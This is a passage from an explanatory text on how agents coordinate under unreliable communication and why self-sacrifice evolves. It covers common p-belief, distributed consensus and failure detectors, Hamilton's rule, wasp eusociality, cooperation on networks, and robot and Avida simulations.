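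A weaker form of common knowledge, called common p-belief, explains why the single message works. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced it. An event is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks it at least that likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. Oyama's (2015) lecture slides on the paper give a way to check all these levels at once. If everyone considers an event at least p likely whenever it occurs, then it is common p-belief whenever it occurs. The arrival of the scout's message meets this condition for p = 0.9, because when it arrives, the partner is certain that it has and the scout is 90% sure. That is more than the 80% these payoffs require. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, it never becomes common p-belief that a companion is trapped for any p of one half or more.

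The result applies to many other games. Suppose each player has finitely many actions and, when the payoffs are common knowledge, the game has an equilibrium in which any player who changed action alone would do strictly worse. That equilibrium also exists when the payoffs are only common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1.

Coordination also becomes easier if agents care about each other's losses. Suppose both lose 4 whenever one goes alone, perhaps because each has a large stake in the other's survival. An agent should then go if it is more than 44% sure that the other will. In the electronic mail game, a scout that has received no confirmation is 47% sure that its message arrived. It expects −1.63 if it goes and −1.89 if it stays home and risks leaving its partner to go alone. The scout therefore goes, which prevents the chain of reasoning that kept everyone at home.

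### Agreeing on a place and a time

A high degree of common belief is not enough for agents to coordinate if they must choose from a continuous range of actions. In Morris and Shin's example, two generals want to meet somewhere along a street, preferably at one end in dry weather and at the other in wet weather. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 90% of the time. Each tries to get as close as possible to where the other is likely to be.

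Suppose the general with the forecast chooses two points, one for each forecast. The other general does best to hedge by choosing points only 80% as far apart. The first then does best to reduce the distance by another 20%, and so on. The only stable arrangement is for both generals to go to the same point whatever the weather. A more accurate forecast slows this process but doesn't change the outcome. Rescuers can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance on a few possible meeting places, because missing each other would then be a large mistake that neither could reduce by moving slightly.

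Uncertain delays can also prevent coordination, even if every message arrives. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second, the agents' clocks don't agree, and every second of acting alone is very harmful. The scout wants to start a second after the earliest time its partner might start, in case the message was slow. The partner wants to wait as long after receiving the message as the scout waits after sending it, in case the message was instant. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, so neither ever starts. If acting alone for a second did little harm, they could start as soon as they sent or received the message.

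### Telling a dead partner from a silent one

A partner may also fail to answer because it is dead. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies computer processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of them. Every message arrives exactly once but can take any length of time. The paper proves that if even one process might stop without warning, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will ever reach a decision.

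The proof first shows that some starting values leave the outcome open. It then shows that whenever the outcome is open, some sequence of steps and deliveries keeps it open. The other processes can't safely ignore a process they haven't heard from, because it may only be slow, and a message on its way to that process may still affect the decision. But if they wait for it and it is dead, they will wait forever.

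Agreement is still possible in practice. Fischer and colleagues note that the problem may be solvable if delays are limited, or if it is enough to reach a decision with probability 1. They also give a procedure that works if more than half of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later.

A common solution is to guess which processes have died. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes processes that regularly send each other "I am alive" messages. If process A doesn't hear from B for long enough, it suspects that B has died. If a message from B then arrives, A withdraws its suspicion and waits longer before suspecting B again. Even if this failure detector makes many mistakes, the processes can reach agreement as long as a majority of them keep working, each dead process is eventually suspected permanently by at least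 one working process, and there is at least one working process that everyone eventually stops suspecting. Until then, false suspicions may delay a decision, but they never lead two processes to decide differently.

Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, an earlier system that forced a process to crash if others wrongly suspected it had crashed. This made the suspicion correct, but the system lost a working process.

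### How long to wait

Suppose an agent has just heard from its partner. In each period, the partner has a 1% chance of dying, and if it survives, it sends a message that has a 10% chance of getting lost. The probability that the partner dies in the first period is 0.01, and the probability that it survives but its message is lost is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. If the agent hears nothing in that period, the chance that its partner is dead is therefore 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. After a second silent period, the chance rises to about 53%.

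| Silent periods in a row | Chance that the partner is dead | Expected loss from abandoning a partner worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18.2 |
| 2 | 53% | 9.4 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.2 |

The last column uses the value of the ten-round partnership in Barclay's model. When an agent abandons its partner after two silent periods, the partner is still alive nearly half the time. If each period of waiting lowers the agent's payoff by 1, it should keep waiting after the third silent period and give up after the fourth.

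The answer is different if the partner might still be saved. Suppose the 1% risk is of an injury that silences the partner and will kill it unless somebody comes, and that a rescuer loses 1 by going. After one silent period, there is a 9% chance that the partner is injured, so the expected return from going is about 1.8. This is more than the rescuer loses, so the agent should go at once, even though about ten in eleven trips will be needless. For a partner worth only 5, the expected return after one silent period is less than 0.5, so the agent should wait for a second, though an injured partner may die in the meantime.

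An agent may therefore need to start a rescue long before it can reasonably conclude that its partner is dead. A detector that only reports "alive" or "dead" can't support both decisions well. Some detectors instead report a level of suspicion, which each application can compare with its own threshold. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 detectors, including several of this kind, on four computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. None was best in every situation. In tests with simulated crashes, where computers sent 100 messages per second, allowing two seconds instead of 50 milliseconds to detect a crash reduced the lowest rate of false suspicions by a factor of about 130.

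In one recording, a working computer went unheard for 219.7 seconds, although its messages normally arrived every hundredth of a second. A storm or a broken radio can block many messages in a row, so the table may mislead by assuming that each message is lost independently. If a lost message is followed by another loss 90% of the time, the chance that a partner is dead after three silent periods is about 13%, instead of 92%.

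### Groups with faulty and selfish members

Larger groups may include members that malfunction and others that follow the rules only when it benefits them. The BAR model, introduced by Aiyer and colleagues, divides members into three types. According to *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024), Byzantine members may do anything, from malfunctioning to deliberate sabotage. Rational members break the rules if this raises their payoff, and altruistic members always follow them. This use of "altruistic" is unusual because it includes members that give up nothing by following the rules.

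A procedure for such a group must work despite the Byzantine members and give the rational ones a reason to take part. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrencies, explains that researchers usually assume rational members expect the worst from Byzantine ones. This makes rational members cautious about breaking the rules. *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* (2012) considers bolder members, which break the rules if they would gain in even one possible pattern of crashes and the group is still certain to agree.

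Game theorists have also defined equilibria that withstand faults. In a (k, t)-robust equilibrium, no group of up to t members can harm the others by misbehaving, and no group of up to k members can gain by breaking the rules together, even if t others are faulty.

These two requirements can conflict, because adding a spare volunteer makes a rescue more reliable but gives each volunteer more reason to stay at home. Suppose two agents are enough to free a trapped companion, and each volunteer fails to turn up one time in ten. Two volunteers succeed 81% of the time and three succeed 97% of the time. But with three, a volunteer makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two turns up, which happens 18% of the time. It will therefore join two others only if the rescue is worth more to it than about 5.6 times what it loses by going. With one other volunteer, the threshold is about 1.1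 times.

A trusted mediator can make robust cooperation easier by collecting everyone's information and telling each member what to do. *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports that members can replace the mediator by talking among themselves if the group has more than 3k + 3t members, where k is the number of selfish members and t is the number of faulty ones. By this rule, a group would need at least seven members to withstand one of each.

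*Rational Consensus* (2020), however, proves that if even one member might crash, no procedure for reaching agreement is safe from manipulation by a member that knows in advance who will crash and when. The group would still agree, but the manipulator could make its own preferred choice more likely. Safety against such a member is a demanding standard, since agents can rarely predict crashes so precisely. *STAKE* (2026) notes that (k, t)-robustness is also impossible in general for systems that keep several copies of a program in the same state.

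### Signalling before a donation game

Agents can also use messages to decide whom to help. In Song, Shen and colleagues' (2026) *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, players can signal that they are willing to cooperate before they play the donation game. Sending the signal doesn't itself lower a player's payoff, and players who send it don't have to cooperate. Each player's strategy determines whether it signals, whether it helps partners that signal, and whether it helps partners that stay silent, so there are eight strategies. The model deducts a small amount from a player's payoff for reasoning, unless the player signals and always helps or stays silent and never helps.

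The main simulations placed 2,500 players on networks with about four neighbours each. Players usually copied neighbours that were doing better, but occasionally switched to a random strategy, which the researchers call exploration. Average cooperation was highest when about one update in a thousand was random. At that rate, the population went through a repeating cycle:

1. Conditional cooperators, which signal and help only those that signal, spread among defectors because they help each other and refuse everyone else.
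2. Unconditional cooperators replace them, because they receive the same help without the reasoning cost.
3. A third type exploits the unconditional cooperators. These players stay silent, refuse to help those that signal, and help others that are silent.
4. Defectors also stay silent, so they receive help from this third type and take over again.

When exploration was very rare, a population of defectors could keep defecting for the whole simulation, because conditional cooperators hardly ever appeared. When exploration was too common, random changes broke up the clusters in which cooperators protected each other.

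Whether exploration helped depended on the network. When anyone could meet anyone, cooperation failed without exploration and barely increased with it. On networks with a few highly connected players, cooperation was already high and exploration reduced it. Exploration also stopped helping when the reasoning cost was high, because the conditional strategies died out. The main simulations covered only values of b above about 4.3 times c, which excludes the example of b = 3 and c = 1. In the simulations that revealed the cycle, b was 51 times c.

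Exploration is also different from unreliable communication. Song and colleagues changed players' strategies at random, but every signal arrived and every player read it correctly. Lost signals would probably hurt conditional cooperators most. If one signal in ten got lost, each member of a cooperating pair would refuse to help its partner one time in ten, while defectors, which ignore signals, would behave as before.

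## Sacrifice for relatives, copies and neighbours

A helper that dies cannot benefit from returned favours, a good reputation or a partner's company. Yet worker honeybees usually die from stinging a mammal, and this behaviour has persisted for millions of years.

Biologists explain self-sacrifice by tracking the inherited trait behind it instead of the agent. A trait that leads some of its bearers to die for others can become more common if enough of the agents they save also carry it, even though each bearer that acts on it is worse off.

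### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, Hamilton published the condition under which such sacrifice can evolve. It depends on relatedness, r, which measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to share the helper's heritable trait.

Suppose that a share p of the population are helpers and that agents play the donation game in pairs. With probability r, two partners have inherited the same version of the trait from a common ancestor. Otherwise, the partner is no different from a random member of the population, and is a helper with probability p. The average payoffs are then

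helper: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

refuser: b(1 − r)p.

The difference is rb − c, so helping spreads when

rb > c.

This condition doesn't depend on p, so it is the same whether helpers are rare or common. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3. In most animals, full siblings meet this condition, with a relatedness of 1/2, but half-siblings (1/4) and first cousins (1/8) do not. If nine in ten agents are helpers and full siblings play each other, a helper earns 1.85 on average and a refuser 1.35. With random partners, a helper earns 1.7 and a refuser 2.7.

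*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists this process, called kin selection, as one of five ways natural selection can produce cooperation. Researchers have also tested the rule on evolving robots. Agents don't need to recognise their relatives for kin selection to work, as long as the agents they help are usually relatives.

An exact copy of an agent has a relatedness of 1, provided that the rest of the population is different. If every agent is a copy of every other, there is no alternative trait for selection to favour or remove. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule depends only on the trait for helping, so the rule gives no special reason to help a copy that has lost that trait, however similar the two are otherwise. The rule works the same way whether or not a copy's survival is also one's own.

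### A warning that kills the caller

Suppose that an agent can give a warning that will certainly kill it but will save n relatives if they hear it. The warning gets through with probability q. The caller loses one life and saves nq lives on average, each of which counts for r. The tendency to call therefore spreads when

n × q × r > 1.

The value of q must exceed one half with four full siblings and one quarter with four exact copies. The table shows the minimum for other groups.

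| Relatives who would be saved | First cousins | Full siblings | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | never |
| 2 | never | never | 0.50 |
| 4 | never | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Dying to save a single copy never spreads, because even a perfectly reliable warning only exchanges one bearer of the trait for another.

These figures assume that a silent caller would have survived and that all the others would have died. If the caller had an even chance of dying anyway, it gives up half a life on average, and a warning to four siblings needs to get through just over a quarter of the time. If the caller would have survived but only two of the four siblings were in danger, the warning saves at most two lives, and no delivery rate is high enough.

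Perception errors have a similar effect. An agent that mistakes a shadow for a predator may die without saving anyone. If nine in ten warnings reach four siblings, at least 56% of the alarms must be genuine for calling to spread. An agent may also mistake unrelated listeners for siblings. If two of the four listeners are unrelated to the caller, their average relatedness falls to 1/4, and calling can't spread if it kills the caller.

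It makes no difference whether the survivors know who called, but selection can only reflect how often warnings got through in the past. If a forest becomes noisier, callers may keep dying for relatives who can no longer hear them until selection reduces the habit.

### Work that survivors can finish

A sacrifice can also be gradual. In many wasps, some females help raise another female's young and have few or no offspring of their own. Larvae may need care for longer than an adult can expect to live. If a female raising young alone dies before they are grown, they usually die too, but when a helper dies, the other adults can finish raising the young she was caring for.

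David Queller argued in *The evolution of eusociality* (1989) that this difference gives helpers a large advantage. (In eusocial groups, some members give up reproduction to help others reproduce.) In *Evolution of eusociality* (1990), Gadagkar agreed that helpers had an advantage but thought Queller had exaggerated it. He argued that Queller's calculation either gave a worker full credit for young it had looked after only briefly, or assumed that a worker could do much more in a given time than a lone female. Gadagkar instead gave workers partial credit for partial work, and called the result assured fitness returns.

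Suppose that young need ten periods of care and that an adult survives each period with probability 0.9. A lone carer must survive all ten, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. A helper in a group gets credit for each period that it survives, so on average it contributes

(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) / 10 = 0.59

of the full work. A parent's relatedness to its own offspring is 1/2. Helping is therefore the better choice when

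0.59 × r > 0.35 × 1/2,

which means that r must exceed about 0.30. Full siblings are well above this. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of danger.

| Chance of surviving each period | Lone carer finishes | Helper's average contribution | Relatedness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

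Although the risk of being destroyed discourages agents from exchanging favours, it encourages them to help relatives. A higher death rate makes working alone less likely to succeed, so helping even more distant relatives can be worthwhile.

This assumes that someone always takes over a dead helper's work. If the work is finished only with probability h, the average contribution falls to 0.35 + 0.24h. With h = 0.5, the relatedness needed, r, rises to 0.37. In a group of two, the only possible successor faces the same danger and has a 0.35 chance of surviving ten periods, so r must exceed 0.40. With h = 0, helping has no advantage over raising one's own young.

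To take over a dead helper's work, survivors also have to notice what is unfinished. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* describes a non-social wasp in which mothers seem to provide each offspring with a fixed amount of food without checking how much is already there. When food was missing, they didn't replace it. A successor that behaved this way could waste much of the dead helper's work.

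### Evidence from wasps

Gadagkar applied the calculation to field and laboratory data on the wasp *Ropalidia marginata* and reanalysed the four species that Queller used. The advantage was at least about as large as that from haplodiploidy, in which males develop from unfertilised eggs. Haplodiploidy gives full sisters a relatedness of 3/4, which is 1.5 times a mother's relatedness to her daughters. In the ten-period example, being in a group multiplies an agent's expected contribution by about 1.7.

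These estimates came from survival data and didn't show that survivors take over a dead helper's work. Shreeves, Cant and colleagues tested this in *Insurance-based advantages for subordinate co-foundresses in a temperate paper wasp* by removing helpers from nests of *Polistes dominulus*. The remaining wasps had more young than a group of their size would normally rear, and they reared the extra ones, so the missing helpers' work was not wasted.

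Survivors may not raise all the young that a dead helper leaves behind. In a tropical hover wasp, groups that had lost helpers brought the larger extra young to maturity but not the smaller ones, and may have fed some of the small ones to the large. A helper that dies early could then lose most of its investment. Losses can also compound, which the ten-period example leaves out. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* reports an experiment on 12 colonies of another paper wasp, in which the researchers removed none, a quarter or half of the new workers early in the season. Colony output rose more than proportionally with the number of workers left, presumably because early workers help to raise more workers. This makes helping more valuable in a colony that keeps its workers, and early losses more damaging.

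The insurance a group provides should also depend on how the species feeds its young. Bonifacii and Field, in *Extended parental care in the mass provisioning silk wasp, Microstigmus rosae*, explain that the advantage of this insurance depends on how long adults can expect to live relative to the period of care. Species that feed larvae gradually care for them over a long period, during which a carer may die too soon. The period should probably be shorter in species that supply all the food at the start.

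Relatedness can't explain all the helping in these nests. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp* (Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues, 2010) reports that nearly a third of the females who join a *Polistes dominulus* nest are unrelated to the dominant female (r = 0). If one of these helpers dies and others finish her work, that does nothing to spread her traits. Yet these females foraged and defended the nest as much as related helpers did.

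The likely explanation is that a helper may inherit the nest. Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues found in *Nest inheritance is the missing source of direct fitness* that subordinate females produced more offspring of their own than lone breeders did, mostly after taking over the dominant position. An unrelated helper must be alive to inherit, so the chance of inheriting can favour hard work but not certain death. Related helpers can inherit too, so although the removal experiment shows that a dead helper's work is preserved, it doesn't show how much of the helping in this species exists for that reason.

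### Neighbours who compete for an empty place

Agents often live near others with the same traits without knowing it. Offspring may settle close to their parents, or agents may copy those around them. Agents that help their neighbours then help other helpers more often than they would by chance.

In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out how far this can go. Each agent in their model occupies a place in a network and has k neighbours. A helper gives each neighbour a benefit b and loses c each time, or ck in total. At every step, one agent dies at random. Its neighbours compete to fill the place with their offspring, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed. Selection favours helping when

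b/c > k.

To see why, consider a helper and a refuser competing for the same empty place, each with k − 1 other neighbours.

1. Because offspring settle next to their parents, the helper has on average one more helper among these neighbours than the refuser has. This is worth b.
2. The helper has given up ck, and the refuser nothing.
3. The agent that died treated both of them alike, so it makes no difference to the comparison.

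The helper is therefore ahead by b − ck. With b = 3 and c = 1, the helper comes out ahead on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but behind on a square grid, where everyone has four. If the help is a warning that arrives with probability q, the condition becomes qb/c > k, so on the ring more than two-thirds of warnings must arrive.

Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their rule with Hamilton's, which can be written as b/c > 1/r. By this comparison, having few neighbours is like having close relatives. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal note in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that a "death" in the model can also represent an agent that drops its old behaviour and copies a neighbour.

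"Favours" here means only that a single helper's descendants have a better chance of taking over the population than they would if helping had no effect. In a population of 500, that baseline is 0.2%, so nearly all new helpers still die out. The derivation assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, that the population is much larger than k, and that the network never changes. In simulations of 100 and 500 agents, b/c > k was necessary but not always sufficient, and the rule fit better in the larger population.

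Whether selection favours helping also depends on how agents divide their time among their neighbours. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, replace k with an "effective degree" that gives more weight to frequent contacts. They assume that all agents spend the same total time interacting. If every agent divides its time equally among five contacts, the effective degree is 5. If every agent instead spends 80% of its time with one contact and 5% with each of the other four, the effective degree is 1/(0.8² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 1.5. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection opposes helping in the first network and favours it in the second. A few close ties can therefore support helping even when every agent has many contacts.

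### When the help itself prevents a death

The neighbour rule depends heavily on how agents replace one another. The table combines results from Ohtsuki and colleagues and from Allen and colleagues for large networks in which each agent has k equally important neighbours.

| How replacement works | Selection favours helping when |
|---|---|
| An agent dies at random, and neighbours with high payoffs are more likely to fill its place | b/c > k |
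| An agent reproduces at random, and its offspring tends to displace a neighbour with a low payoff | b/c > k |
| A random agent keeps its behaviour or copies a neighbour, favouring high payoffs | b/c > k + 2 |
| An agent with a high payoff reproduces, and its offspring displaces a random neighbour | never |
| An agent with a low payoff dies, and a random neighbour fills its place | never |

In both cases where helping fails, the reason is that the helper strengthens its own competitors. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) explains how this happens in the fourth row. A neighbour that receives help is more likely to reproduce, and its offspring may then displace the helper. This extra competition exactly cancels the benefits of living among other helpers.

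The last row matters most for agents that save each other's lives. If a low payoff makes an agent more likely to die, helping a neighbour keeps it alive, but also keeps it in a place that the helper's own offspring might have filled. In a full network, where nobody can reproduce until somebody dies, the second effect cancels the first.

Zukewich and colleagues argue that such exact cancellation is fragile. They let a simulated population switch at random between the first rule in the table and the fourth. As long as it used the first rule at least sometimes, helping could spread if the benefit was large enough compared with what the helper gave up. The rarer the first rule, the larger the benefit had to be. Natural populations don't follow a strict order of births and deaths, so the two effects will rarely balance exactly. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized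 death-birth process*, found that helping is harder to sustain if the current occupant's payoff also counts when others compete for its place. Beyond a certain weight on that payoff, no benefit is large enough.

### Populations with empty places

Saving a neighbour is less self-defeating when there is empty space. Klemm and Khalil (2020), in *Altruism in populations at the extinction transition*, simulated a grid in which places could stay empty. An agent without neighbours died at a baseline rate. Each neighbouring helper reduced an agent's death rate by a quarter of this baseline, while each neighbour a helper had raised the helper's own death rate.

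When the benefit is four times the cost, a helper surrounded by four helpers dies at a quarter of the baseline rate, and one surrounded by four refusers dies at 1.25 times the baseline rate. A refuser surrounded by four helpers doesn't die at all while they remain. Refusing is therefore safer in any given surroundings.

Even so, as the baseline death rate rose, the population went through four stages: only refusers, then a mixture of refusers and helpers, then only helpers, and finally nobody. Refusers alone can't maintain a population once the baseline exceeds about 0.62, but helpers can survive harsher conditions by protecting one another. In the mixed stage, the total population grew as the baseline death rate rose, because the number of helpers increased faster than the number of refusers fell. When Klemm and Khalil made some parts of the grid more dangerous than others, the local mixture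 depended on the local danger in much the same way.

At the edge of extinction, everyone was a helper as long as the benefit was even slightly greater than the cost. But when one life was lost for each life saved, helpers disappeared at every level of danger. Hamilton's rule likewise does not favour an agent dying to save one copy of itself.

Klemm and Khalil also kept the last helper and the last refuser alive so that they could measure long-run averages. Without that protection, a real population close to extinction could easily lose its few remaining helpers by accident before conditions began to favour them.

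In *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation* (Szolnoki, Antonioni and colleagues, 2014), agents on a grid die if their payoff is below a survival threshold and otherwise reproduce into an empty place. This resembles Smirnov's fixed cost of survival, with space added. In one example, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.2. With a threshold of 1.5, a defector survives with one cooperating neighbour, and a cooperator survives with two, even if its other two neighbours defect.

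The result depended on where the empty space was. When agents and gaps were mixed across the whole grid, defectors limited the spread of cooperators. When the same mixture filled only a patch in the middle, cooperators at its edge spread outwards. Defectors couldn't follow, because a defector with no cooperator beside it earns nothing and dies. Cooperation did best at intermediate survival thresholds. If the threshold was very low, agents survived whether or not they cooperated, and if it was too high, none could reach it.

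Wider contact made cooperators more vulnerable. In another example, each agent played 40 others and needed a score of at least 29 to survive. A defector gained 2 from each cooperator it played, and the cooperator lost 1. A cooperator with a full set of neighbours therefore died if more than five of them defected, whereas a defector needed only 15 cooperators to survive. Without free space, the defectors spread until there were no cooperators left to exploit, and then died out too.

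### Losing the best-connected agents

In many networks, a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, simulated such networks with 5,000 players and an average of four connections each. Perc deleted some players and their connections, then let the rest play the prisoner's dilemma and copy neighbours who were doing better.

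Removing up to 6% of players at random had no visible effect on cooperation. But when the temptation to defect was at its highest and the best-connected 3% (150 players) were removed, defectors replaced 87% of the cooperators that would otherwise have been there. The loss was smaller when defecting was less tempting.

Well-connected players matter because others copy them. A cooperator with many contacts earns more as its neighbours start to cooperate, which makes others even more likely to copy it. A defector in the same position does well until its neighbours copy it and stop helping. Its payoff then collapses, and a cooperator can replace it. Removing these well-connected players removes this advantage for cooperation. The network also splits into separate pieces once about 2.8% of the best-connected players are gone, close to the point where the loss of cooperation was greatest.

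The neighbour rule assumes that payoffs have little effect on who spreads. That assumption does not hold in Perc's simulations, where the large payoffs of a few players drive the copying. The rule might suggest the opposite of Perc's result, since removing highly connected players reduces the average number of neighbours.

Whether a group can tolerate losses therefore depends on which agents it loses as well as how many. Random accidents would mostly remove agents with few contacts. But an agent with many contacts may hear more calls for help and take more risks, and an enemy might target it. Perc suggests that this is why kings and presidents have bodyguards, but his simulation is weak evidence for that because it removed players only once and never replaced them.

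### Competition between groups

Sometimes a whole group dies. In Nowak's version of group selection, a population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Refusers do better than helpers within any mixed group. But groups with many helpers grow faster, and a group that reaches its maximum size may split in two, in which case another group disappears to make room. If splitting is rare and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours helping when

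b/c > 1 + n/m.

With 20 groups of up to ten members, b must be more than 1.5 times c. With two such groups, it must be more than six times c, because the groups compete much less. The destruction of groups allows helping to spread here, since groups of helpers would otherwise have nowhere to expand.

Local structure inside the groups doesn't always make this easier. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) examines groups whose members interact on a network, where successful agents' offspring replace random neighbours (the fourth rule in the table above). Competition between groups then has to be stronger than if members met at random.

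Biologists have argued for decades about whether to explain sacrifice through competition between groups or through inclusive fitness, which weights an agent's effects on its relatives by their relatedness. For the fatal warning, both approaches give the same result. Suppose that groups of five consist entirely of callers or entirely of non-callers, and that only the lookout notices a predator. If the lookout stays silent, only it survives. If it calls, it dies but saves the other four with probability q. Groups of callers therefore have more survivors on average if 4q > 1, which is also the condition Hamilton's rule gives for four exact copies. If groups instead form at random in every generation, warnings help non-callers as much as other callers, and both approaches predict that fatal calling will disappear.

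Researchers can still disagree about what causes sacrifice. In a 2010 paper also called *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that standard natural selection theory explains insect colonies better than inclusive fitness does. They argued that workers are best understood as an extension of the queen's inherited traits, and that relatedness doesn't cause them to give up reproduction. Critics who extended the model concluded that relatedness does matter, and that the original model couldn't show this because it assumed high relatedness throughout. They also found that workers could evolve to be in conflict with their queen.

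The two views could be tested in colonies where a queen dies and an unrelated female replaces her. If relatedness causes workers to sacrifice themselves, selection should favour workers that take fewer risks for the new queen's young, provided that they can detect the change. We have less reason to expect this if workers simply carry out a programme inherited from the old queen. The paper wasps that worked equally hard for relatives and non-relatives don't show which view is right, because they might inherit the nest. Workers that can never breed would be a better test.

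## Experiments with digital organisms, robots and learning agents

Researchers who work with computer programs and simulated robots can set how closely agents are related and how much a helper gives up, then follow the population for hundreds of generations. Field biologists can't choose how closely two wasps are related, and can seldom measure a helper's sacrifice exactly. The researchers running simulations also decide what the agents can sense and signal, and whose success counts. Some of these decisions strongly influence the result.

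### Robots that share food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), Waibel, Floreano and Keller simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of c points or give it up, in which case the other seven divided b points. A simple neural network with 33 inherited connection strengths controlled the robot's wheels and this choice. The robots couldn't signal, and none died during a trial. Robots that collected more points, from their own food or from others' gifts, passed on more copies of their genome.

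The researchers set relatedness by cloning. A group of eight identical robots had a relatedness of 1, a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another had about 0.75, and a group of eight robots drawn at random had 0. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b. For each of the 25 combinations, 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots evolved for 500 generations.

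Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When r equaled c/b, the robots shared about half of their food on average, as they had at the start, but the populations drifted in different directions.

The usual derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small effects. In the two combinations that Waibel and colleagues examined more closely, over 40% of medium-sized mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, yet the rule still held. But the robots could share from the first generation, because sharing was built in as one output of the neural network, with a fixed cost and benefit. They also competed for reproduction across the whole population, so a robot that helped its group didn't strengthen its closest competitors, whereas helpers in a crowded network do.

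In an earlier experiment, described in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), robots in groups of ten could push small tokens alone or large tokens together. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it, and a large one earned a point for everyone in the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens and related robots evolved to push the large ones.

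*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) found a similar contrast in pairs of robots. Robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help often, while those with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by accident. These robots had no memory, so they couldn't have returned favours.

### Programs that explode

Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014), in *More Bang For Your Buck*, studied helpers that, unlike these robots, die for others. They took the idea from certain *E. coli* bacteria, which produce a toxin until they burst. The toxin kills nearby bacteria that lack resistance. The dead cell's relatives are usually resistant, so they survive with fewer competitors.

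The experiment used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space on a grid. The researchers provided an instruction that gave a program a 5% chance of exploding each time it ran. An explosion killed the program and every unrelated program in the five-by-five block around it. Two programs counted as unrelated if their code differed by at least four instructions.

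If a program explodes among relatives, the benefit b is zero, however closely related the survivors are, because there is no competitor to remove. In some populations, programs could therefore evolve to use a second instruction, modelled on quorum sensing, in which bacteria release a chemical and estimate from its concentration how many of their own kind are nearby. The instruction measured the share of surrounding cells that held relatives. A program could then evolve to explode only when this share was below a threshold, which could also evolve.

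After about 3,000 generations, each program ran the sensing instruction about once and the exploding instruction about twice. An instruction that did nothing ran only 0.04 times per program, so selection had favoured both sensing and exploding. The threshold settled at about 92%, so a program might explode if roughly two of the 24 cells around it held strangers or were empty.

| | With sensing | Without sensing |
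|---|---|---|
| Explosions per program (median) | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Competitors killed per explosion (mean) | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the two rows suggests that programs with sensing killed about three-quarters as many competitors as programs without it, while losing less than half as many of their own. If the benefit to relatives is proportional to the number of competitors killed, the relatedness needed for exploding to spread falls by nearly 40%. The signal prevented many of the deaths that would have achieved nothing, although death was no less harmful to the programs that did die.

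Johnson and colleagues then had hand-written programs of the two types compete directly. The sensing type won all 30 contests when it began with half of the population and all 30 when it began with 95%, but lost all 30 when it began with 5%. This is probably because each type's explosions kill the other, so the more common type does most of the killing. Better information can therefore make a sacrifice more effective without helping it spread when it is rare. Sacrifice can also evolve without sensing, as earlier Avida experiments had produced suicidal explosions without it, mainly where relatives lived close together.

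Communication was unusually safe in this experiment because the software itself compared the programs' code, so no program could pass itself off as a relative. Programs could still make mistakes, since an empty cell counted the same as a competitor, and a program that sensed early and exploded late acted on old information. In further experiments, Johnson and colleagues found that more accurate sensing generally went with a greater competitive advantage. They had also deliberately kept sensing quick, which made it easier for sensing to evolve.

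### Restraint when food is scarce

In Montanier and Bredeche's *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* (2011), 100 simulated robots could help by eating less, rather than by dying as the Avida programs did. Each robot used one unit of energy per step, and if its battery ran out, it stopped and lost its genome.

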